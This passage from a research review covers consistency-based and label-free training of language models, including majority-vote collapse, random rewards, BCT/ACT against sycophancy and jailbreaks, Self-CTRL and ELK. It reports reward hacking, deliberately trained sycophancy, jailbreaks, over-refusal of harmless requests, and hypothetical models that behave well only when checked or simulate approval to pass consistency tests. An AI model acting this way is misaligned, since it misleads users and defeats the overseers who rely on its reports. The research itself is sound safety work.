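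If the correct answer had started with 40%, the same arithmetic would have made the model almost always right. Suppose this happens on 60 of 100 questions, and a wrong answer leads on the other 40, as in the table. Average accuracy rises from 38% to 60%, even though accuracy on those 40 questions falls from 35% to almost nothing. If training on each question affected only that question, accuracy could never exceed that of the original majority vote. Zuo and colleagues exceeded it, by more than 20 percentage points in one test on AMC, so training on some questions must have improved answers to others.

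He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a reward for confidence. Training changed the correctness of the model's greedy answer on only three problems, and one of those changes was from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already favoured.

When training data contain many questions whose majority answer is wrong, the errors can spread. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes training in which accuracy rose and then fell sharply. The pseudo-labels had been getting less accurate before the fall. Masking the wrong pseudo-labels kept performance stable, which is good evidence that they caused the collapse. Masking isn't a practical remedy, because identifying the wrong labels requires an answer key.

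### One answer to every question

A model can also get full reward without solving anything, by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes. On two sets of maths problems, the model's best results matched those from training on correct answers. On a harder set called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached. It then collapsed, and the reward jumped at about the same time. By then, the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the problem.

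*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example of a model that still reasoned correctly after its final answers had collapsed. After 846 steps on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also found the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. All its samples agreed on 0, so both answers got full reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) likewise reports that this kind of collapse on maths hardly affected a model's performance on coding and general-knowledge tests.

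Unlike a vote on one question at a time, comparing answers to different questions would reveal this failure, because a sucrose problem and a wheel problem should not have the same answer.

Shafayat and colleagues delayed or prevented the collapse in several ways. They could stop training at peak accuracy by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, equal to 1% of the training data. They also took labels from a single round of majority voting over the original model's answers and kept them fixed, which gave similar accuracy and was much more stable. Finally, they trained only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most. This required no answer key and gave results comparable to training on correct answers for the whole set.

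He and colleagues found that stability also depends on the number of problems. With the same number of training steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable on up to 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that with few problems a model learns particular answers without changing its general behaviour. With about 17,000 problems, even their most stable settings failed after roughly 1,000 steps. Training on a small test set, as Zuo and colleagues did, is therefore less likely to lead to collapse than using the same method on a large collection of problems.

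The timing of the collapse in a short run may still help a developer choose a model. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. He and colleagues define the collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1%. Measuring reward accuracy requires an answer key, although they present the short run as a test that needs no correct answers.

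### Rewards for confidence

Some methods reward a model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. If only two tokens are possible, probabilities of 0.5 each give an entropy of 1 bit, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits. Training can reward low entropy at each step, or a high probability for the whole solution. A related measure, self-certainty, is the average distance of the model's next-token probabilities from a uniform distribution.

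Rewarding confidence and rewarding agreement can favour different answers. Suppose two solutions reach 42 by different routes in hesitant wording, and a third reaches 17 with nearly every token highly probable. A vote rewards the two that reach 42, while a confidence reward favours the third.

Confidence rewards can also fail by distorting the length of answers. Rewarding a solution's total probability encourages very short answers because, as with coherence scores, each extra token lowers the total. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003. Rewarding low average entropy encourages longer answers, because a model can lower the average by repeating predictable text. He and colleagues saw both problems in training. Self-certainty and majority voting deteriorated more slowly than the other rewards they tried.

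*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewarding base models based on their internal signals could work as well as or better than rewarding correct answers early in training, but did little for models already tuned to follow instructions. This suggests that much of the early gain comes from skills that ordinary fine-tuning also brings out.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

He and colleagues also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but accuracy on two separate maths tests had improved. Training can evidently help for reasons unrelated to whether the rewarded answers are correct.

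The best-known evidence for this comes from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, including one assigned at random. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

| What training rewarded | Gain |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority answers | 27.1 |
| Wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random choices | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

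Majority voting beat random rewards by only 5.7 points, so most of the gain for this model and test is weak evidence on whether agreement is a sign of truth. Zuo and colleagues got some of their largest gains with the same model and test.

Their results with Llama are stronger evidence for voting. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards had little effect on Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, whereas training on majority votes raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 15.1 points. The two studies used different set-ups, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the votes gave Llama some real information.

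Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a common safeguard that stops rewarding a token once training has raised its probability by a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 0.10 reaches the limit at 0.12, but one at 0.90 never does, because its limit would be 1.08. Random rewards can therefore strengthen patterns that are already common. Qwen, for example, often reasons by writing code, which often helps it solve maths problems. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that code appeared in about 65% of Qwen's solutions before training and over 90% afterwards.

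Another explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic that it could not have seen, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers. Memorisation may not explain everything, because *Checking the Checkers* cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. It also cites an argument that clipping is too weak to account for those gains.

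How far pretraining has progressed also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compared versions of a model from different stages of training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Some versions from a later stage, called mid-training, reached high accuracy with random rewards too. These results fit the idea that random rewards bring out abilities a model already has. A study of majority voting therefore needs a comparison with random rewards, on questions the model has not seen, to show that the gain comes from agreement.

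### Adding more independent evidence

Tan and colleagues found that different models share few self-consistent errors, so agreement across several models should be better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among repeated samples from one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. On seven benchmarks, choosing by agreement across several models was more accurate than the usual single-model vote, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. The paper used agreement only to select answers, so the result doesn't show how training on those choices would change a model.

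Different models can still share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

A calculation or a computer program can provide evidence that depends less on what the model has already learned. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check solutions, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't keep gaining votes. He and colleagues tried a simpler check, having the model verify its own expressions in a puzzle where it combines numbers to reach a target. This worked much better than rewarding low entropy, and accuracy kept rising. Verification helps where checking an answer is easier than finding it. No quick calculation can settle whether MSG is harmful, and several models may have learned the same mistake about it from the same web pages.

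## Training for the same behaviour across prompts and self-descriptions

Other methods train for consistency directly rather than using it as a source of labels. They teach a model to behave the same way when an irrelevant part of the prompt changes, or to describe itself in a way that matches what it does.

### Three ways to optimise φ

In their position paper, Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine the consistency function φ with an ordinary training objective L, such as imitating good example answers.

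With a hard constraint, the developer maximises L but allows only models that never violate φ. Training improves a model in small steps, and an all-or-nothing rule doesn't show which step would help. Developers therefore tend to enforce hard constraints while the model is in use, by generating answers and discarding any that break the rule, which leaves the model unchanged. Checking an answer to the MSG question would also require generating the answer that a user with the opposite opinion would get.

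With a soft constraint, the developer maximises L + λ × (average φ). In the MSG example, any λ above 1.4 stopped the contradiction.

The third method, posterior regularisation, finds the consistent distribution q closest to the model's distribution p, then moves the model towards it. Training maximises L − KL(q ‖ p), where q is chosen to minimise the KL term. The published formula adds this term instead of subtracting it, which would reward the model for moving away from q. In practice, researchers sample sets of answers, keep the consistent ones and fine-tune the model on them.

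Suppose a model answers "safe" with probability 0.9 to the user who thinks MSG is safe, and with probability 0.3 to the other user. If the developer samples one answer for each user, both answers will be "safe" 27% of the time and "harmful" 7% of the time. The other 66% of pairs contradict each other, so the developer discards them. Of the remaining pairs, 79% are "safe". A model that learns this distribution answers "safe" to each user with probability 0.79, and its two answers agree 67% of the time, up from 34%. A second round raises the probability of "safe" to 0.94. Like repeated majority voting, repeated filtering makes the initially favoured answer nearly certain, whether or not it is true.

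In all three methods, L also has to discourage evasive answers, because telling both users "it depends" gets a φ of 0, the highest possible score.

### Using the answer to a clean prompt

When two answers conflict, φ doesn't determine which one to change. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which always changes the answer given to the prompt that contains a misleading cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares BCT with a new method that works on activations.

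BCT starts with a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2. A second, "wrapped" prompt adds a cue to the same question, such as the user's remark that they like the answer 5. The model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt. This needs no answer key, but if the model gets the clean question wrong, it learns to repeat the mistake whatever the user suggests.

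The model writes its own targets, so they are always up to date. Example answers from older models can be outdated, either because the developer has since changed its guidelines or because the older model was less capable.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the same pairs of prompts but never trains on an answer. It minimises

average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the activations of the model in training and h₀ is those of the original model. The average covers every layer and all the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Those tokens are identical, but their activations differ because each one depends on the text before it, including the cue. If two activations are 0.5 and 0.6 on the wrapped prompt and 0.2 and 1.0 on the clean one, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25.

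Irpan and colleagues first checked that matching activations could help. They overwrote Gemma 2 2B's activations on a wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the change. Overwriting a single layer raised the figure only to 65%, so ACT trains on all layers.

### Results on sycophancy and jailbreaks

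Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a user's wrong suggestion to general-knowledge questions. Each table cell gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the suggested answer, then its accuracy on the same questions without the suggestion.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
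| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% / 90.3% | 89.2% / 89.1% | 86.7% / 87.8% |

Both methods made the Gemma models much less sycophantic with little or no loss of accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by about three points, while the gain from ACT was within the margin of error.

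Using older answers as targets hurt accuracy more. Gemini's accuracy fell to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also tried direct preference optimization, with the clean-prompt answer as the preferred response and the wrapped-prompt answer as the rejected one. This outperformed the other methods on the smallest model but made Gemini more sycophantic.

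A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. Irpan and colleagues treated this as inconsistency too, and trained on requests that a model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

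| Requests answered | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused more harmless requests, so part of the safety gain may come from a general tendency to refuse. The harmless sets are small (86 and 105 prompts), and their prompts look more suspicious than most ordinary requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce the problem, but they did not test this.

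BCT and ACT also changed the network in different ways. As BCT made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, the model's activations on the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. ACT kept the activations close but hardly reduced the loss that BCT minimises. A model can therefore learn to give the same answer with and without a cue while processing the two prompts differently.

### Matching a model's rules to its behaviour

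*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) applies consistency training to a model's descriptions of itself. The model states a rule about how it handles a type of request, and separately responds to a request of that type. φ scores whether the rule predicts the response. The model doesn't see the response when it states the rule, or the rule when it responds, so it can't make up a rule to fit the response.

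To train a model's explanations, the researchers hold one response fixed, sample several rules and reward those that predict the response best. To train its behaviour, they hold one rule fixed and reward the responses that fit it. They can also train both at once, with a weight on each.

The first Self-CTRL experiment used imaginary coins, which allow an exact φ. A model was trained to produce strings of flips for 100 named coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. It also learned to state that chance for 50 of the coins, but saw only flips for the other 50. Self-CTRL then trained the model's explanations on 40 of the flips-only coins, leaving ten for testing.

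φ was the log-probability of the model's own flips if its stated chance were correct. If the model produces 70 heads and 30 tails, a stated chance of 0.7 scores 70 ln 0.7 + 30 ln 0.3, or −61.1. A stated chance of 0.5 scores −69.3, and 0.9 scores −76.5. The best answer is therefore the one that matches the model's behaviour.

R² measures how closely the model's stated chances match its own flips. It is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 training coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten test coins. A model trained on the true chances of the other 90 coins scored 0.62 on the same ten, so training on the model's own flips worked about as well as training on true chances, though ten coins is a small test. Raters have no reason to prefer one number over another here, so the improvement can't come from learning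 what people like.

In the second experiment, on refusals, Pres and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to state in two or three sentences its rule for handling a certain category of requests, such as those that might elicit hate speech. No formula can check whether a response follows such a rule, so eight copies of the model acted as a jury, each using a different ethical framework. φ was the share of jurors that judged the response compliant. The researchers expected jurors to disagree about vague rules, which would lower φ.

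A model can be perfectly consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded the model for engaging with requests its rule didn't forbid and mixed in ordinary instruction training.

The next table shows how useful the stated rules were to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one test, Gemini predicted whether Llama would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rule. The "gain" is the improvement in accuracy divided by the largest improvement possible, so going from 60% to 90% is a gain of 0.75. In another test, Gemini used the rule to write requests that Llama should refuse, and the researchers counted how many Llama refused. The last column is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that got past Llama's refusals.

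| Training | Gain from the rule | Expected refusals that occurred | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% |
| Explanations | 0.81 | 92% | below 15% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% |
| Behaviour | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% |

Training the explanations made the rules far more informative, and training the behaviour made the model safer. But after behaviour training, reading the rule made Gemini's predictions of the responses worse, even though the jury of Llama copies rated the responses as more consistent with the rules. Rewarding good responses without reference to any stated rule was slightly better than behaviour training at producing the expected refusals, so the rule may have contributed little there. Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless everyday requests from 1% to 10%.

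Explanation training has a different weakness. It can make a model's self-description more accurate without improving its behaviour. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks the model to read applicants' personal statements and point out minority candidates who might struggle with a university's traditional values. Before this training, the model's stated rule forbids promoting discrimination, but it agrees to help, so φ is 0. After the training, it still agrees, but its stated rule now forbids only things like suicide instructions and recipes for explosives, so φ is 1. φ rises because the description no longer includes a standard the model didn't meet, and a developer who looked only at φ would miss that the behaviour is as bad as before.

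Narrow rules may also explain some of the 92%. If a rule mentions only extreme harms, Gemini will tend to write extreme requests, which the model was likely to refuse anyway. The 400 borderline requests are better evidence, because Gemini wrote them without seeing the rules.

Without the extra safeguards, the model tended to settle on the rule "be safe" for every situation. This rule may be true by the model's own idea of safety, but nobody could use it to predict a refusal. The training requests matter too. Qwen3-8B answered almost everything, so φ had few refusals to test, and vague rules scored as well as specific ones.

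### Could consistency training create a self-model?

In an appendix to their position paper, Pres and colleagues consider the objection that training a model to describe itself consistently might have the unwanted side effect of giving it a lasting representation of itself. The model could memorise a separate description for each kind of behaviour, but as the number of checks grows, it may become more efficient to store one representation of what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it.

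Such a self-model could help a system recognise that it is the one being trained or tested. If the system also had harmful aims, it could behave well and give consistent answers whenever it expected someone to be checking, and pursue those aims at other times.

Pres and colleagues reply that this calls for care but is no reason to abandon the method. They want developers to keep testing for deception and for awareness of being tested. They also argue that a model trained to describe itself faithfully should be easier to oversee, and might report an intention to deceive. They think deception also becomes harder to maintain as the checks cover more situations.

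The strength of the reply depends on those checks, and φ can compare a description only with behaviour that occurs during training. If a model behaves well in training and badly elsewhere, the description "I behave well" still gets the highest score. The Self-CTRL study did not test whether descriptions stay accurate under deliberate attempts to make them fail, and its researchers expect the method to miss rare behaviour. Neither the objection nor the reply has been tested directly.

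### Consistency training on faulty models

BCT assumes that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when the model already has a fault. They deliberately trained four faults into open models with 7 to 70 billion weights:

- reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests
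- emergent misalignment, in which training on risky financial advice leads to harmful behaviour on other subjects
- a spurious correlation, in which the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance"
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem.

They then applied BCT, ACT and five other kinds of consistency training, in which the model labels new prompts and is then fine-tuned on those labels. Self-confidence keeps the most probable of three answers. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and has a separate ranking model choose one. Multi-view keeps an answer only if it matches the model's answer in another format. Self-refinement has the model improve a draft, and self-rewarding has it score its own answer.

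Africa and Mani report 602 runs, but their main tests add up to 682 because the tables contain 80 runs each for BCT and ACT rather than 80 for the two combined. The next table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often each fault appeared in models with up to 20 billion parameters. Before consistency training, the average rates were 76% for reward hacking, 18% for emergent misalignment, 40% for the spurious correlation and 78% for sycophancy.

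| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Multi-view | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |

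Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani also counted the runs in which each fault became less common. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs, reward hacking in 63%, the spurious correlation in 50%, as expected by chance, and sycophancy in 25%. ACT reduced sycophancy in 2 of 20 runs and BCT in 7 of 20, though the BCT result could be due to chance.

The large effects of BCT and ACT call for caution. After this training, the models scored 26% and 28% on a general-knowledge test where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%, although the tables of general accuracy are not fully consistent. A badly damaged model may be unable to exploit a scoring loophole, which would look as if the training had fixed reward hacking. Agreeing with a user's arithmetic may also be easier for such a model than checking it.

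Africa and Mani also ran a standard test of harmful compliance. The faulty models had scored close to zero, but their average rose to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score increased in 489 of 494 runs. A higher score on this test means more compliance with harmful requests, although in one appendix they treat the increase as an improvement in safety.

### Why choosing between answers explains little

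Several of these methods generate a few answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show the fault, choosing the top answer makes faulty labels more common, and choosing from more answers strengthens the effect. They also prove that faulty labels become rarer if higher-scoring answers are less likely to show the fault.

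Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score, and 60% of those are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the rest. A single random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of three random answers has a high score unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight, so it is sycophantic 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5% of the time. With more answers to choose from, this rate approaches 60%. If both groups were 50% sycophantic, choosing the highest-scoring answer would not change the rate.

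The measured curves were mostly close to this flat case. For one 70-billion-weight model, the rate of reward hacking ranged only from 47% to 56% across groups of answers with different scores, so choosing the highest-scoring answers could change the share of faulty labels by only a few percentage points. Yet some models' reward hacking fell by far more after training. The theorem covers only the labels, so a small change in them could still have a larger effect on the trained model. Another experiment suggests a different possible cause. When Africa and Mani generated only one answer per prompt, leaving nothing to choose from, self-rewarding reduced reward hacking by 22 percentage points, more than it did with 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers.

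In greedy self-training, the model fine-tunes on its single most probable answer to each prompt, with no scoring or comparison. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as many of the consistency methods did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training a model on its own answers, whether or not anyone checks them for consistency. Diverse decoding and BCT still reduced reward hacking significantly more than greedy self-training did.

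Africa and Mani attribute the general effect to a shift in distribution, meaning that the labels as a whole differ from what the faulty model would normally produce. They define a measure of this shift but don't show that larger shifts go with larger effects. It is also unclear why a single sampled answer should differ much from the model's normal output. An experiment that mixed in labels from other models doesn't settle the question, because the reported fall of 39 points is larger than the starting rate of 22.78%.

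Greedy self-training barely changed average sycophancy (−0.7 points), while four of the five labelling methods raised it by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and choosing answers makes sycophancy worse, but the evidence is weak. Only multi-view did significantly worse than greedy self-training in a direct comparison, and most of the methods also sampled at a higher temperature, which could have contributed to the rise. Sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model chose the answers, but by only 1.5 points on average, and it fell in only 2 of 20 runs.

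They suggest that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens coherent ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms. The labels written by a small and a large model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But the pattern changed with model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Larger models may exploit loopholes more systematically, which would make reward hacking a coherent fault. This explanation is tentative because there was only one random seed per model.

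### Why the two studies disagree about sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that both methods increased it on average. Africa and Mani point out that the earlier study used ordinary models, which usually answer a clean prompt without flattery. Their own models were already sycophantic, so even the answers to clean prompts could be sycophantic, and training would then spread that behaviour.

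This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It contains no user suggestion for the model to agree with. Their BCT and ACT models also lost general ability, which is another possible cause, since Irpan and colleagues saw little change in accuracy.

The side effect on sycophancy also depended on the type of model. Averaged over the five labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Reward hacking fell by about 15 points in both. Instruction tuning therefore seems to protect against the rise in sycophancy, although the comparison involves one pair of models and doesn't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

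Africa and Mani advise developers to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test for it again afterwards. For BCT, the developer also has to check the answers to the clean prompts, because the model will learn to repeat them. Irpan and colleagues did this in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only the harmful requests that the model had refused when asked plainly.

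## Whether a consistent model only imitates preferred answers

Consistency training tends to spread whatever answer a model already favours, so its effect on truthfulness depends on where that answer came from. A common worry is that the model got the answer by imitating people, but "imitation" can mean several things, which consistency training affects differently.

A model trained on human labels can copy the labellers' errors. If crowdworkers wrongly mark "MSG builds up in the body" as true, the model will learn to do the same, and correcting the labels would correct the model. Training without human labels removes this source of error, but labels can still influence the model indirectly, for example if the model used as a prior has had preference training.

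A model can also answer by predicting what a person would approve of. It then gives a false answer about MSG whenever the person judging it would believe that answer, even on questions no labeller has seen. Training without labels doesn't remove this ability, because pretraining on human writing teaches a model a lot about what people believe.

A model can also be consistent by sticking to one character's opinions. A base model learns to continue text in the manner of whoever seems to be writing it. If its first few answers sound like a food campaigner's, it becomes more likely to express the campaigner's other opinions, whether or not a rater would like them. Qiu and colleagues saw a stylistic version of this when Claude 3.5 Haiku began to answer science questions in the tone of its emotional answers.

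Experiments can distinguish these explanations. If a model predicts a judge's approval, its answers should change when the judge is better informed. If it is playing a character, its answers should change when the prompt describes a different author. Neither change should have much effect on a model that has learned wrong labels.

### A reporter and a simulator

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, analysed the problem of approval. This report came before the similarly titled paper about probes on models trained to answer untruthfully.

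In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. But the diamond may look safe only because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, even though the video doesn't show it.

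The developer therefore adds a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation, and trains it to match people's answers in cases simple enough for them to be sure what happened. This could produce a direct reporter (originally called a "direct translator"), which translates what the predictor represents about the diamond into human terms. It could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe. After a theft that nobody could detect, the direct reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

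If the labels are all correct, both reporters match them perfectly, so the training loss doesn't favor the direct one. If the labellers make mistakes, the simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes. Asking the model about its honesty doesn't help either. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines asking such a model whether it is now completely honest, and the model answers yes because that is what the questioner is most likely to believe.

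Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that the direct reporter may stop being simpler than a simulator as predictors grow. Training might favour the direct reporter at first, because a simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size, while translating the predictor's state into statements about diamonds could become very complicated if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms. They look for any possible case in which a method fails, so they don't estimate how often real training produces a simulator.

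### How a simulator can pass consistency checks

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also discusses comparing a reporter's answers across cases. Suppose two attempted thefts involve nearly the same actions, but the tampering is visible in only one of the videos. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it looks suspicious. A crude simulator would fail this check because it processes each video separately. But penalising inconsistent answers could also produce a simulator that predicts which set of answers will look consistent to a person.

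The MSG example shows how a false account can satisfy consistency rules. Suppose the designers require a model to give opposite answers to "MSG is safe" and "MSG is harmful", and to call MSG safe if it calls the trials that found no harm well run. A model that predicts which answers people who fear MSG would approve of can satisfy both rules by calling MSG harmful and the trials badly run. If the designers add a rule about what makes a trial well run, the model can answer that these trials did not meet the standard. The designers can catch the model only if the rules lead to a question whose answer they already know.

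Real people contradict themselves, so an exact simulation of a person would fail some consistency checks. Training a model to pass those checks would then favour simulating someone with the same beliefs but fewer contradictions, who could still be wrong about topics such as MSG.

The best reply to this argument is that answering honestly may take less computation than simulating preferred answers consistently. If the designers choose at random which cases to compare, a simulator can't determine in advance which other answers it has to match, and may need to consider a huge number of possibilities. Christiano, Cotra and Xu suspect that some quick way of cheating will usually exist, but they describe their argument as far from conclusive and think a check that strongly favours honesty may exist.

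The organisation later offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that looks for sudden changes in a reporter's answers. In its example, a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so nobody can see it happen. A simulator reports the theft nine times and then switches to reporting that the diamond is safe, although the theft has barely changed.

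The Alignment Research Center replies that a small change in a predictor's internal state can represent a large change in the world, just as inserting "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence. A direct reporter's answers could therefore change abruptly too. Other proposals used consistency constraints to stop a reporter from inventing answers where people are unsure. These constraints don't determine the answers to questions that the observations leave open, which can include whether anyone has tampered with the camera.

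### The argument for optimism

All this shows that a simulator could pass, not that consistency training produces one. The work of Wen and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues suggests a more optimistic argument, with four premises:

1. The base model represents which answers are true separately from which answers people approve of.
2. Under the base model, true answers fit together better than preferred ones.
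3. The search for consistent answers finds the true set.
4. A model fine-tuned on that set also gives true answers to new questions, including questions that people can't judge.

The argument needs all four. A base model could represent the truth perfectly well, for example, while the search settles on something else.

### Whether a base model knows more than its judges

The experiments with probes on untruthful models support the first premise, since they show that a network can represent the truth while its output is false. Wen and colleagues also tested it with a task that people do badly, which was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the one more likely to be the man's. Five annotators with extensive experience of reading and writing got about 60% right on 100 test pairs. A Llama base model using labels from Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) got 80%,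 about the same as with correct labels.

With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap. A model that perfectly predicted the annotators' answers would have scored about 60%, so ICM must have drawn on something else. The annotators' labels were often wrong even though they always followed the consistency rule that swapping the two posts should reverse the answer.

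The result is less informative about the search itself. When Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test, the untrained model scored about 75% without any examples, compared with about 65% in the original study. Prompts with correct labels raised this only to about 78%. In their rerun of ICM, label accuracy peaked at about 65% before falling to about 60%. Labels from GPT-4o, a chat model with extensive preference training, had led to 77% in the original study. So the base model could clearly do the task better than the annotators, but most of that ability was available without ICM.

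The true answers in this task also don't contradict a popular belief that appears often in the model's training data. Many web pages discuss whether MSG is harmful, but few discuss who wrote a particular blog post.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM should fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned it. The "correct" answer was always the poem that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

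This is a useful control, because a higher score would have suggested that the correct labels were leaking into the method. It also shows a difference from a reward model, which could learn this taste from examples of the person's choices. ICM can find only concepts that the base model already connects with the task, so it doesn't automatically pick up whatever a particular group of raters likes. It could still pick up widely shared preferences, because the pretraining text is full of them. A base model might, for instance, connect "helpful" with "agreeable". Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets such instructions as intended.

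### Whether true answers fit together better

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from a test in which Qiu and colleagues used a weak judge, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million weights), to score GPT-5's solutions to hard applied mathematics problems. GPT-5 wrote some solutions honestly and was instructed to make others "incorrect but convincing". Each set of solutions covered about five related problems.

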